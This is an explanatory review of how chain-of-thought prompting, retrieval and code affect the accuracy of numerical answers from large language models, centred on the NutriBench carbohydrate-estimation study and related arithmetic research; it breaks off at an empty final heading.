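# Whether chain-of-thought prompting and retrieval augmentation improve factual numerical accuracy in large language models

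## What goes into a numerical answer, and how its error is measured

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask chat assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT, for figures such as the carbohydrate in a meal, a country's growth rate, or the maximum dose of a drug. The reply is usually a plausible number, whether or not it is right. Two remedies are common. Chain-of-thought prompting instructs the model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval, fetches relevant records or passages from an outside source and adds them to the model's input. How much each helps depends on where in the answer the error arises.

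*NutriBench* (Hua, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) tests carbohydrate estimates from meal descriptions. Its example is a lunch of a cup of bottled water, a piece of thin-crust pepperoni pizza and a cup of low-sugar chocolate milk. No table lists that lunch, so a model has to work out the total grams of carbohydrate in several steps. Chain-of-thought prompting and retrieval augmentation affect some of these steps more than others.

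| Step | In this lunch | Writing out steps | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the quantities | Three items; the "piece" of pizza has no stated weight | Can stop the model from skipping an item | Depends on this step, since the item names become the search |
| Obtain a value for each | Carbohydrate in the pizza and in the milk | Uncertain | Replaces recall with a record |
| Match units and definitions | A record per 100 g against one piece; ordinary against low-sugar milk | Can bring the conversion into the open | Can introduce the mismatch |
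| Calculate | Multiply by the amounts and add | The most direct effect | None directly |
| State the result | Give the total, in grams | Can keep the total in line with the working | Puts other figures in view that the model may report instead |

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave this lunch four totals under four prompts. Asked directly, it answered 36 g without showing any steps. Asked for steps, it put the pizza at 30 g and the milk at 24 g, and answered 54 g. With database records in its input but no steps, it answered 28.39 g, the record's exact figure for 100 g of pizza, and left out the milk. With both records and steps, it answered 52.88 g, after assuming that a piece weighs 100 g and miscopying 28.39 as 26.39. The milk record also did not mention low sugar. One lunch is not enough to estimate average error, but it shows that mistakes can enter at many different points.

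Riccio, Maturo and Brezeanu (2026), in *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights*, tested some of these steps separately. They gave seven models the names and exact weights of 168 foods, at nine weights from a quarter of the usual portion to four times it, and asked for the total energy. The models read the weight correctly nearly every time. When asked separately for the energy per 100 g, they had median errors of 9% to 21%. But in four of the seven, the estimated total grew much too slowly with the weight. For Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, doubling the weight raised the estimate by 63%. These four models could give the energy per 100 g when asked for it but did not apply it when asked for the total.

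Putting the correct energy density in the prompt, as a perfect retrieval system would, brought three of the four models close to proportional scaling. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, which gave the per-100 g figure as the energy of the whole portion in 28% of its answers. The improvement in the other three is a slightly odd result for retrieval, because they could already state densities with a median error of 11% to 13%. Most of the gain came from having the figure in the prompt, where the models multiplied it correctly. An instruction to think step by step also brought three of the four models close to proportional scaling.

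A medical test shows more clearly that retrieval and code reduce different kinds of error. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 940 clinical calculations from patients' notes and used another language model to sort the mistakes by type. With step-by-step prompting, the model made 757 formula errors and 426 arithmetic errors. Retrieving formulas from a reference library reduced formula errors to 211 but arithmetic errors only to 318. When the model instead wrote Python code that was then run, arithmetic errors fell to 91 but formula errors stayed high, at 776. Errors in reading values from the notes fell from 301 to 213 with retrieval but rose to 416 with code. The counts are approximate because the sorting model agreed with human experts only 73% to 90% of the time, depending on the type of error, but the large shifts well exceed that disagreement.

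### How a model writes a number

A model writes a number one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words or short strings of digits, and each new token joins the input from which the model predicts the next. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), early Llama models and the Qwen family use one token per digit, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open-weight models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. With one token per digit, a model that has written 54 can still add another digit, which would turn it into a number in the 540s.

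Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, point out that the order of magnitude is therefore often not fixed until late in writing the number. Yet their small classifier predicted the coming number's power of ten with over 90% accuracy from the activations of Llama-2-7B before the model had written any digit. Their task was continuing artificial series of numbers, so the result may not carry over fully to factual questions. If it does, a model answering the lunch question directly has to do most of the recall, the conversion and the sum before it writes the first digit.

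Handling a number's value and calculating with it are also separate abilities (Ni, 2026, *Numeracy in Large Language Models*). A model may treat 0.5 and 50% as the same quantity and still multiply wrongly.

### Steps from a prompt and steps from training

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method of placing worked problems in the input. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3; the worked solution states that the cans hold 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The researchers did no further training. On a benchmark of school-style word problems, the largest models more than doubled their scores, though the gains were tiny or negative on problems with a single arithmetic step. Putting the working after the answer left scores about where they were with no working, and replacing the working with a row of dots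 did no better.

A later variant, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Kojima and colleagues, drops the examples and adds only the sentence "Let's think step by step". It often helps less than examples written for the task. Hua and colleagues used both. Their prompt tells the model to split the meal into items with serving sizes, work out the carbohydrate in each, and report the total, and three worked meals follow. The plain prompt contains the same three meals with the totals alone, so the comparison is fairly clean. (One of the worked meals contains a slip: it multiplies 25.3 by a half and gets 25.3.)

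Developers can also train a model to write out its steps. A reasoning model learns to produce long working before it answers, often with a setting that turns the working on or off or limits its length. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes how the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded it for correct answers in the required format, without first showing it worked solutions. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Developers can also train a model on examples with the steps written out. The carbohydrate examples in *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) list the foods, give a figure for each and add them up, which are much the same steps as in the NutriBench prompt.

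Older studies mostly ask for steps from models that would otherwise answer at once, while recent ones mostly test models that already work through a problem, sometimes with the working switched off for comparison. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that asking reasoning models to think step by step brought only marginal gains and took 20% to 80% more time, while other models improved modestly and gave more variable answers. The reasoning models were already working through the questions in the baseline, so the comparison measures the effect of the added request and doesn't show whether the working itself helps.

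### Recall and retrieval

A model answering closed-book has no access to outside sources, so every value it uses comes from parametric recall, meaning what it stored in its weights during training. Chain-of-thought prompting by itself leaves the model closed-book. The model can rearrange what it recalls and use it in calculations, but it receives no new data.

Retrieval does add data, and the answer depends heavily on which data it adds. In an early test that Türkoğlu reports, a system with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia named world leaders correctly 70% of the time for 2016 and 4% for 2018. Replacing the copy changed the answers without retraining. In the lunch example, the system has to turn the description into food names, search a nutrition database for each one, and give the closest records to the model. It can just as easily give the model an accurate record for the wrong food, or one that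 lists the right food's values per 100 g instead of for the amount eaten.

### Measuring the error

Write *e* for the model's estimate, *t* for the true value and *n* for the number of estimates. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the two:

mean absolute error = sum of |e − t| / n

It comes in the unit of the quantity, here grams, which makes it easy to interpret and also lets large meals dominate the average. Percentage error corrects for size:

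percentage error = 100 × |e − t| / t

A miss of 7 g is 35% of a 20 g snack and 5% of a 140 g dinner. The formula breaks down when the true value is zero, as it is for the bottled water, and it is lopsided: a positive estimate can never fall short by 100%, but it can overshoot by any amount. For rough estimates, where answers may be off by a factor of ten or a thousand, it is more sensible to count the distance in powers of ten:

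order-of-magnitude error = |log₁₀(e / t)|

Estimates of half and double the true value both score 0.30. Riccio and colleagues use the same measure with natural logarithms and convert the average back into a typical error factor. For Llama-3.1-8B at a quarter of the usual portion, the factor was 2.43, or 0.39 of an order of magnitude. The choice of unit matters in their results. Three of the four models that scaled badly had larger error factors on the smallest portions than on the largest, but in kilocalories all four did far worse on the largest portions, with median errors of 135 to 193 kcal, compared with 18 to 45 kcal on the smallest.

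None of these measures shows the direction of the error. The same four models overestimated the smallest portions by 47% to 130% and underestimated the largest by 20% to 34%. At the usual portion they averaged only 2% to 10% too high, so a test on usual portions alone would have found little bias.

Tolerance accuracy asks only whether an estimate is close enough, within some fixed distance *d*:

tolerance accuracy = 100 × (number of estimates with |e − t| ≤ d) / n

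Hua and colleagues set *d* at 7.5 g, half the amount that one unit of insulin covers by a common rule of thumb. Other tests use a percentage, such as the 5% in the original version of the medical benchmark or the 1% in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026). For a snack with 20 g of carbohydrate, 7.5 g is a generous allowance and 5% is only 1 g, so accuracy figures from different tests are hardly comparable.

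Tolerance accuracy and mean absolute error can disagree about which model is better. Suppose one model is off by exactly 7 g on every meal. It scores 100% within a 7.5 g tolerance, with a mean error of 7 g. A second model is exact on 80% of meals and off by 30 g on the rest, so its accuracy is lower, at 80%, but its mean error is better, at 6 g. If the tolerance were 6.5 g, the first model would score zero and the second would still score 80%. A person dosing insulin would probably still prefer the first model, because a 30 g error changes the dose by about two units. *ROAM-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, partly avoids this problem by also dividing each error by the tolerance, so that 1 is the limit of what is accepted. With a 7.5 g tolerance, the 7 g errors would become 0.93 and the 30 g errors would become 4.

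Grading with a tolerance can also accept a number that the model reached through incorrect steps. When Wang and colleagues graded the formula, the inputs and the arithmetic as well as the result, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Rounding may explain part of that fall, since they also replaced the 5% margin with a much tighter one.

### Questions the model declines

Hua and colleagues told the models to return −1 if they did not know. The share of questions that get a real figure is the answer rate:

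answer rate = 100 × (questions answered) / (questions asked)

Accuracy on the questions a model answers can overstate its ability unless the share it declined is also reported. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it declines 40, of which it would have got 35 wrong, then 45 of its 60 remaining answers are right. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 75% even though it has not learned anything.

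Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measured this on general factual questions, many about obscure subjects. When asked plainly, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of them, and 53.3% of its answers were false. When explicitly told to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29%, and 22.0% of those answers were false. But the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 45% to about 23%. When the researchers made it guess on the questions it had declined, they found that it had withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

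Leaving declined questions in the denominator has the opposite fault, because it counts them the same as wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24% and wrong on 75%. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and declined the rest. Accuracy alone puts o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

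In the carbohydrate test, asking Google's Gemma2-27B for steps raised its accuracy within 7.5 g from 45.61% to 49.35%, but also raised its mean absolute error from 13.33 g to 13.74 g. Its answer rate rose from 88.65% to 96.79%. If declined meals count as misses, about 51% of the answered meals fell within 7.5 g both times, and the whole gain in accuracy came from answering more. If the mean error covers only answered meals, the extra answers could also explain its rise, even if the earlier estimates got no worse. An average error of about 18 g on the extra eight meals per hundred would be enough.

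## A direct test of both methods on carbohydrate estimates

The Gemma figures come from a study that directly compared the two methods on a single numerical task. For the version of NutriBench published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Hua and colleagues gave 11,857 meal descriptions to twelve language models. They compared a plain prompt, chain-of-thought prompting, retrieval, and both methods together. They tested all twelve models with the plain and chain-of-thought prompts, but tested only GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 and 405 billion parameters) with the retrieval prompts.

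The meals come from records of what people ate in 11 countries. The American records are from What We Eat in America, a national dietary survey, and the others are from a collection run by two United Nations agencies. GPT-4o-mini turned each list of foods into a short description, and human checkers added anything it had left out, such as the salt and cow's milk in one snack. Some descriptions give weights in grams, which the researchers call metric servings, and others give natural servings, such as a cup or a slice. For countries outside the United States, the researchers produced natural servings by matching each food to one in an American database and using its portion sizes. About 85% of the matches they checked were right, so some of those servings are based on the portion size of a different food.

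The models could decline to answer. Accuracy is the share of estimates within 7.5 g of the recorded carbohydrate. About half a unit of insulin covers 7.5 g, though this varies from person to person.

This threshold is much easier to meet for small amounts. A quarter of the single-food meals contain less than 6.47 g of carbohydrate, and a model that answered 5 g for all of them would score 100%. Differences in carbohydrate content also complicate the comparison between countries. GPT-4o's mean absolute error on single-food meals rose with their carbohydrate content, and its error by country ranged from 2.20 g for Nigeria to 15.12 g for Sri Lanka. Hua and colleagues take this gap as a reason to train models on more diverse diets, but they also found that countries with larger errors generally had more carbohydrate per meal. Some of the gap may therefore come from the amount of carbohydrate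 rather than how well the models know a cuisine.

### The effect of writing out steps

On average over the twelve models, chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy from 43.24% to 47.46% and the answer rate from 95.59% to 97.14%. The extra answers explain little of the accuracy gain. Even if the accuracy figures count declined meals as misses, accuracy on answered meals rose from about 45% to about 49%. For Gemma2-27B, however, the extra answers could account for the whole gain.

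The average gain of four points across twelve models is modest but probably more than noise. When Hua and colleagues reworded the plain instructions three times for GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy stayed between 50.75% and 52.70%, a spread of about two points, or half the average gain. A change of one or two points in a single model, however, could easily come from the wording.

The gain grew with the number of foods in the meal, as one would expect if listing the items keeps a model from skipping one or adding them up wrongly. For the lunch of pizza and chocolate milk, both answers with written steps counted the milk, but the answer from retrieval alone left it out. The omission lowered an otherwise good estimate by more than 20 g, putting it far outside the tolerance. The copying error in the combined answer changed the estimate by only 2 g.

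GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting did best, with an accuracy of 66.82%, a mean absolute error of 8.61 g and an answer rate of 99.16%. A third of its estimates still missed by more than 7.5 g. The researchers examined 100 meals on which it was wrong by more than 50 g. In every one, GPT-4o identified the foods and amounts, set up the right sum and calculated it correctly, but used a wrong carbohydrate value for at least one food.

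This is fairly strong evidence that, once a capable model writes out its steps, the largest remaining errors come from the values it recalls. The researchers looked only at very large errors, so smaller ones may have other causes. A wrong value for "a cup of rice" can come from a mistake about the rice's carbohydrate content, about how much a cup of it weighs, or both. And because the researchers did not examine the plain prompt in the same way, it's unclear how many parsing or arithmetic mistakes the steps had removed.

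The researchers also compared 2,940 meals with high errors and 2,939 with low errors, each group about a quarter of the dataset. The high-error meals contained more foods, 2.13 against 1.81 on average, and far more carbohydrate, 64.58 g against 24.13 g. (Hua and colleagues write that the high-error meals were heavier too, but the weights they print run the other way, so they may have swapped the two figures.)

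### The effect of retrieval

The researchers tested the retrieval prompts on three models, but not on GPT-4o, the model whose errors they had diagnosed. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether retrieval would reduce those errors, though it seems the obvious remedy if recalled values cause the largest ones.

The retrieval system looked up each food by name, without its amount, in 450,182 entries from FoodData Central, the US Department of Agriculture's food composition repository. The results depended on the model and on how the description gave the amounts.

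| Model | Metric servings | Natural servings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70B and 405B | Retrieval clearly beat both closed-book prompts, with or without steps | Retrieval helped somewhat over the plain prompt, but steps alone beat steps with retrieval |
| GPT-4o-mini | Retrieval barely beat the plain prompt, and steps alone beat steps with retrieval | Steps alone beat steps with retrieval |

The explanations for these results are hypotheses. Hua and colleagues suggest that the models did poorly on natural servings because they could not use records given per 100 g. Only 13,048 of the foods in the database, about 3%, came with a natural serving size, so the mismatch was real. But the researchers did not add serving sizes to the records and rerun the test, which would have shown whether the mismatch caused the poor results.

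Other evidence supports part of their explanation. Riccio and colleagues report that in an early version of NutriBench, most of GPT-3.5's errors with retrieval came from using a value per 100 g without converting it to the amount eaten. In their own experiment, most of the newer models they tested could do this conversion. When the prompt gave both the weight of a food and its energy per 100 g, six of the seven models came within 5% of the correct product in at least 93.7% of their answers. If the prompt says only "a slice", a model still has to recall how much a slice weighs, which a record per 100 g doesn't provide. The missing portion weight therefore seems a more likely obstacle than the multiplication, at least for models from 2025 and 2026.

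Hua and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's training data already included nutrition values per 100 g. If so, retrieved records would add little for metric servings, and a wrong record could lead the model to a wrong answer where it would otherwise have been right. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on a guess about OpenAI's training data.

The prompts may also have made retrieval less effective. They put the records after the word "Context" and never mention them again. The three worked meals that follow are the same as in the closed-book prompts, and none uses a record. The chain-of-thought version states that a cup of oatmeal has 27 g of carbohydrate without giving a source, so the examples in effect demonstrate recall. These results therefore apply to a fairly basic form of retrieval, and a prompt that showed how to pick a record and scale it to the portion might well have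 done better.

The paper contradicts itself on which kind of serving was harder for the models without retrieval. According to a heading and a figure caption, most models did better with natural servings, but the body text states the opposite. In an appendix, GPT-4o's accuracy on a small subset of American meals is 63.16% with metric servings and 57.58% with natural ones. Those percentages correspond to 24 of 38 meals and 19 of 33, so two more correct answers with natural servings would have closed the gap. The paper doesn't settle the question, but the heading is probably right about most of the models, because the researchers guess that the GPT-4o models had learned metric values in training. That guess makes the most sense if those models were the exception in doing better with grams.

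### Training on the database, and human experts

Hua and colleagues also used FoodData Central to fine-tune Gemma2-27B for the task, training it further on about 608,000 meal descriptions made from the database. With the plain prompt, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 45.61% to 61.71%, whereas asking the original model for steps had added less than four percentage points. Fine-tuning also reduced the mean absolute error from 13.33 g to 9.57 g, and the fine-tuned model answered every question.

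The training helped other models too, even with only about 59,000 descriptions. Llama 3.1-8B rose from 36.20% to 46.84%, and the 70B version from 42.05% to 49.61%. Gemma reached 56.71% with the same smaller set, so most of its improvement came without the full dataset.

The size of the gain fits the finding that recalled values are the weak point, although the training may also have taught the models what the database counts as a standard portion. FoodData Central also distributes the food table behind the American survey, so the training examples probably overlap with the source of the correct answers. The gain could be smaller for foods outside such tables. The experiment also does not show whether training a model on a database works better than letting it search one, because Gemma was not tested with the retrieval prompts. Even after training, Gemma remained about five points behind GPT-4o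 with chain-of-thought prompting.

The researchers also asked three professional nutritionists to estimate the carbohydrates in 72 of the American meals. At first the nutritionists could not use apps or the web, to keep them from finding the correct answers in the source database. They later said that looking foods up is part of their normal work, so the researchers repeated the task with look-up allowed, but only one nutritionist returned results.

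| Estimator | All meals | Metric servings | Natural servings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutritionist, no look-up | 42.45% | 39.47% | 45.45% |
| Nutritionist, with look-up | 59.72% | 73.68% | 44.12% |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 60.56% | 63.16% | 57.58% |

Look-up nearly doubled the accuracy on meals given in grams but didn't change it on meals given in cups or slices. The Llama models showed much the same pattern, which suggests that the difficulty with natural servings isn't peculiar to language models. Anyone who looks up a value per 100 g still has to judge the weight of the portion. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because it comes from one person and fewer than 40 meals of each kind.

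The overall percentages for the nutritionist with look-up and GPT-4o both work out to 43 correct meals, out of 72 for the nutritionist and 71 for GPT-4o, so the two scores are even closer than they appear. The published comparison therefore supports the claim that GPT-4o matched a nutritionist who could look things up, and was far faster. The nutritionists took 43 minutes on average without look-up, while GPT-4o-mini finished in two minutes.

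The researchers ran 44,800 simulations of people with type 1 diabetes who dosed insulin from the estimates, to see how the errors would affect patients. Blood glucose was dangerously low 4.18% of the time with GPT-4o's estimates and 6.76% to 8.79% of the time with the nutritionists'. It was within the safe range 69.88% of the time with GPT-4o's estimates and about 66% to 67% of the time with the nutritionists'. The simulations used estimates the nutritionists made without looking anything up, so the results probably overstate GPT-4o's advantage over a professional at work.

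### Later studies

NutriBench tested models from 2024. Hua and colleagues extended the dataset to 24 countries in April 2025, but later nutrition studies have rarely repeated the full comparison of prompts. *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, for example, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and two other chat models in late 2025 with one fixed prompt. Carrillo-Larco (2025), in *LLMs for energy and macronutrients estimation using only text data*, gave an open model ten worked examples with reasoning steps and then fine-tuned it on the diets of American adolescents. These designs can compare models or training, but they don't show whether the reasoning steps themselves improved accuracy.

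The energy study by Riccio and colleagues does compare direct answers with written steps, using the four models whose estimates had scaled poorly with weight. The researchers asked each model for the kilocalories in a stated weight of food. When the models gave only a number, doubling the weight raised the estimate by an average of 22% to 66%, depending on the model. When they wrote out steps, it rose by 89% to 106%, close to the correct 100%. On the smallest and largest portions, direct answers to the study's longer food-logging prompt were typically off by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, and answers with steps by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9. Asking only for the energy per 100 g and multiplying in code reduced the typical error further, to a factor of 1.2 to 1.4.

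The answer format also mattered. The food-logging prompt asks for a list of items with their weights, energies and any assumptions. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off, raised its estimate by 97% with this prompt when the weight doubled, but by only 62% when it had to reply with a bare number. A fixed form may therefore provide some of the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting, although Riccio and colleagues did not test which part of the form helped. The estimates of gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with its reasoning on at the lowest setting, rose almost in proportion to the weight with either format, so the wording of the prompt may matter less for such a model.

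Some of the NutriBench researchers have since trained models to reason item by item. In *From Critic to Confidence*, they fine-tuned two small Qwen-3 models on worked carbohydrate estimates and tested them on 4,826 NutriBench meals. This reduced the mean absolute error, but the models' confidence was poor at indicating which estimates were wrong. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers. Basing the reward on how close an estimate was to the true value produced smaller errors than giving the same reward to every estimate within 7.5 g. This makes sense because, under the second method, reducing a 40 g error to 10 g doesn't increase the reward.

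Information about the meal can help as much as a food table. *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5* (2026) cites an earlier test in which ChatGPT-4o's average percentage error was 18.1% with moderate detail about a meal and 13.7% with the full ingredients. The extra detail identified what was in the meal, which a general nutrition database cannot do.

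The pattern on nutrition knowledge questions is similar to that on NutriBench but less consistent. Azimi, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and Consistency of LLMs in the Registered Dietitian Exam*, gave three models 1,050 multiple-choice questions. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's score from 91.92% to 94.32% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 90.04% to 92.32%, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 90.78% to 88.82%. Retrieval raised GPT-4o's score by about one point and lowered the other two models' scores by about a point each, so either method can make a model worse. Choosing among options is quite different from estimating grams, so these scores are weak evidence about numerical error.

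The most useful study on retrieval with newer models is about Chinese food. *Short-Term Continuous Glucose Forecasting with Large-Language-Model-Derived Nutrient Estimates* (Ma, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used the food diaries of 112 people with diabetes. Five models, including DeepSeek-v3.1 and GPT-5-mini, reasoned step by step and gave the nutrients in each food per 100 g. Code then multiplied these values by the amounts eaten, which avoids the conversion problem in NutriBench.

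The diaries contained 1,926 different foods, and only 94 of them exactly matched an entry in the standard Chinese food table. Most were prepared dishes, which a table of raw ingredients doesn't list. So the researchers built a retrieval system for DeepSeek-v3.1 that searched for similar entries and, if these weren't good enough, broke the dish into ingredients and searched for each one. They report that this improved the nutrient estimates. The comparison is a little uneven, because they scored retrieval on 383 prepared dishes and direct answers on those dishes plus the 94 foods in the standard table.

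The better estimates made little difference to forecasts of blood glucose. In the three hours after a meal, the typical forecast error was 36.6 mg/dl without any nutrient estimates, 34.7 with DeepSeek's direct estimates and 34.9 with retrieval. Over the full day, it was 27.1 with direct estimates and 27.0 with retrieval. Neither difference between the two methods was statistically significant. Errors in the diaries may be part of the reason, since people leave out foods and misjudge portions, and retrieving a more accurate value per 100 g doesn't correct either mistake.

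## How step-by-step working reduces errors of calculation

In NutriBench, writing out steps helped more for meals with more foods, which also require more calculation. Studies of arithmetic suggest why steps help more when there is more to calculate.

### Why written steps make a calculation easier

A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence for that token. To answer 983 × 43 directly, a model has to work out six partial products (900 × 40, 80 × 40 and so on) and add them before it can reliably produce the first digit. If it writes the products down, they become part of the input for later tokens. It can then add them one at a time: 36,000 + 3,200 = 39,200, then 39,200 + 120 = 39,320, and so on up to 42,269. Each of these sums is much easier to predict than the whole product.

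*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) states the argument mathematically. Without written steps, the number of operations a transformer (the type of network behind these models) can do in sequence is limited by the network's depth. Writing T intermediate tokens can raise that number to T. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the usual proofs treat the written tokens as the memory of a simple computer, whose program the transformer carries out one step at a time. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that written steps add little power if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but add real power if it grows in proportion to the length.

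Multiplication and division of whole numbers fall within TC⁰, the class of problems that *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) and similar work associate with transformers that answer without intermediate steps. This theory therefore doesn't prove that ordinary arithmetic needs written steps. When a model fails at multiplication or division, the likely cause is the method it learned, and different training might fix it.

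Writing out steps helps only if each step is small enough for the model. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) tested a very small, six-layer model trained to write out the partial products in problems such as 983 × 43. The model got the single-digit multiplications right and could add two numbers almost perfectly. But the training format made it add as many as nine numbers in a single step, and it scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication.

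Much larger models also struggle when they leave the steps out. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to add two numbers and write "just the answer". Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most of the models made a noticeable number of errors by 20 digits. Shifting one number a few places to the side and carrying wrongly in a column that adds up to 9 or 10 together accounted for 63% of GPT-5's errors and 88% of Claude's.

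Carrying is hard for a model because it writes the first digit first. The sum 4,567 + 5,432 is 9,999, but 4,567 + 5,433 is 10,000, so the last column decides how the answer begins. (The instruction restricts only the visible reply. Some of these models may still have done some reasoning out of sight, in which case the test understates how hard it is to answer in one go.)

Many factual questions involve a series of short numbers rather than 20-digit ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that paired common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, then asked for the sum of the numbers paired with some of those words. The models did not have to recall any facts or choose a method, so the errors came from looking up the numbers and adding them. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not add more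 than six numbers with 80% accuracy. Writing out the steps raised this limit considerably.

A written mistake also stays in the input. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals earlier in a conversation, the models made more mistakes later, and asking for written steps did not prevent this. Larger models were no better protected. The reasoning versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, were unaffected, possibly because they worked out each new answer without referring to the earlier ones.

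### The original result and a review of later ones

In a 2022 test by Wei and colleagues, the largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-style word problems, when the examples in their prompts showed the steps as well as the answers. Google's PaLM 540B solved 17.9% of the problems with answer-only examples and 56.9% with eight examples that included the steps.

Working step by step raised PaLM's score from 42.2% to 94.7% on a set of problems that needed several operations, but it made no difference on single-operation problems, where PaLM scored 94.1% either way.

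Writing only an equation worked less well on GSM8K. LaMDA 137B, an older Google model, solved 6.5% of the problems with no working, 5.4% with an equation and 14.3% with full steps. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA's equation was 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. With full sentences, it found that he scored 5 points in the second half and 9 in total. (The equation mixes up minutes and points but does in fact come to 9, so LaMDA got the right answer wrong by miscalculating a wrong formula.)

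Wei and colleagues also had a Python program recalculate the equations in the models' working. This raised PaLM's score only from 56.9% to 58.6%, so arithmetic errors explained a small part of its remaining mistakes. The researchers also read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions, and 54% had major errors in understanding or coherence. The rest were almost right, with flaws such as a miscalculation or a missing step.

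*To CoT or Not to CoT* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the benefit of step-by-step working extends beyond mathematics. Among the papers from three 2024 conferences, Sprague and colleagues found 110 that compared step-by-step answers with direct ones, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain from working in steps was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking a coin through several flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues do not count this difference as a success, because written steps use more computation and a fair comparison would allow the direct method the same amount.

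They then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Written steps raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K but made little or no difference on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

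An equals sign is a crude marker of calculation, partly because a model that writes out its working is more likely to produce one, but it identifies calculation fairly well. However, some questions with numerical answers require no calculation. A model may be able to recall a country's growth rate, for example, and the review gives little reason to expect written steps to help with such a question.

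### Planning, execution and code

Sprague and colleagues split each problem into planning and execution to find out where the gains came from. Planning means identifying the quantities and how they relate, and execution means doing the operations. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. Planning gives the equation 1.2 × the true number = 48, and execution divides 48 by 1.2 to get 40.

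The researchers had the models write plans for the mathematics problems as short Python programs. They then compared three ways of getting an answer from each program: the model answered immediately, the model worked through the program step by step, or a Python interpreter ran it. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K and a version of it with larger numbers. The researchers also used two sets of logic problems, for which the plans were logical formulas and a theorem prover replaced the Python interpreter.

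For many models and datasets, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the improvement over direct answers. Carrying out the plan step by step mattered more, and giving the plan to a solver worked even better in most cases. Sprague and colleagues call chain-of-thought prompting "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver.

The advantage of code is that an interpreter does every operation exactly, while a model has some chance of making a mistake at each one, so its longer calculations are more likely to go wrong. In the addition test by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually ran a short Python script when it had the option, and its errors almost disappeared. The few that remained occurred when it didn't run a script or copied the result incorrectly.

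However, code cannot correct a wrong plan. If a model takes 20% off Courtney's 48, the interpreter will do the arithmetic correctly and return 38.4 people, but the answer will still be wrong. For the same reason, code did not reduce the formula errors in the clinical calculations described earlier.

Planning also becomes a bigger obstacle as problems get harder. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) tested a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model often made calculation errors with both three and four numbers, but with four it made far more planning errors, which a calculator would not fix.

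*Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic checking with GPT-5.4 mini on 1,000 questions about financial reports, each requiring at least two operations. One system retrieved evidence and answered in a single attempt. The other planned first, and a checker then tested each draft's arithmetic, units, time period and citations without knowing the correct answer. If a draft failed, the system could try again.

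With the largest budget, a single attempt answered about 40% of questions correctly, and the system that added planning and checking answered about 44%. With a budget equivalent to 1,000 output tokens, the single attempt got 18% right, but the checked system got only 0.1% because planning used up the budget it needed to answer. The scoring required an exact match, which may partly explain the low scores.

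### What reasoning models have changed

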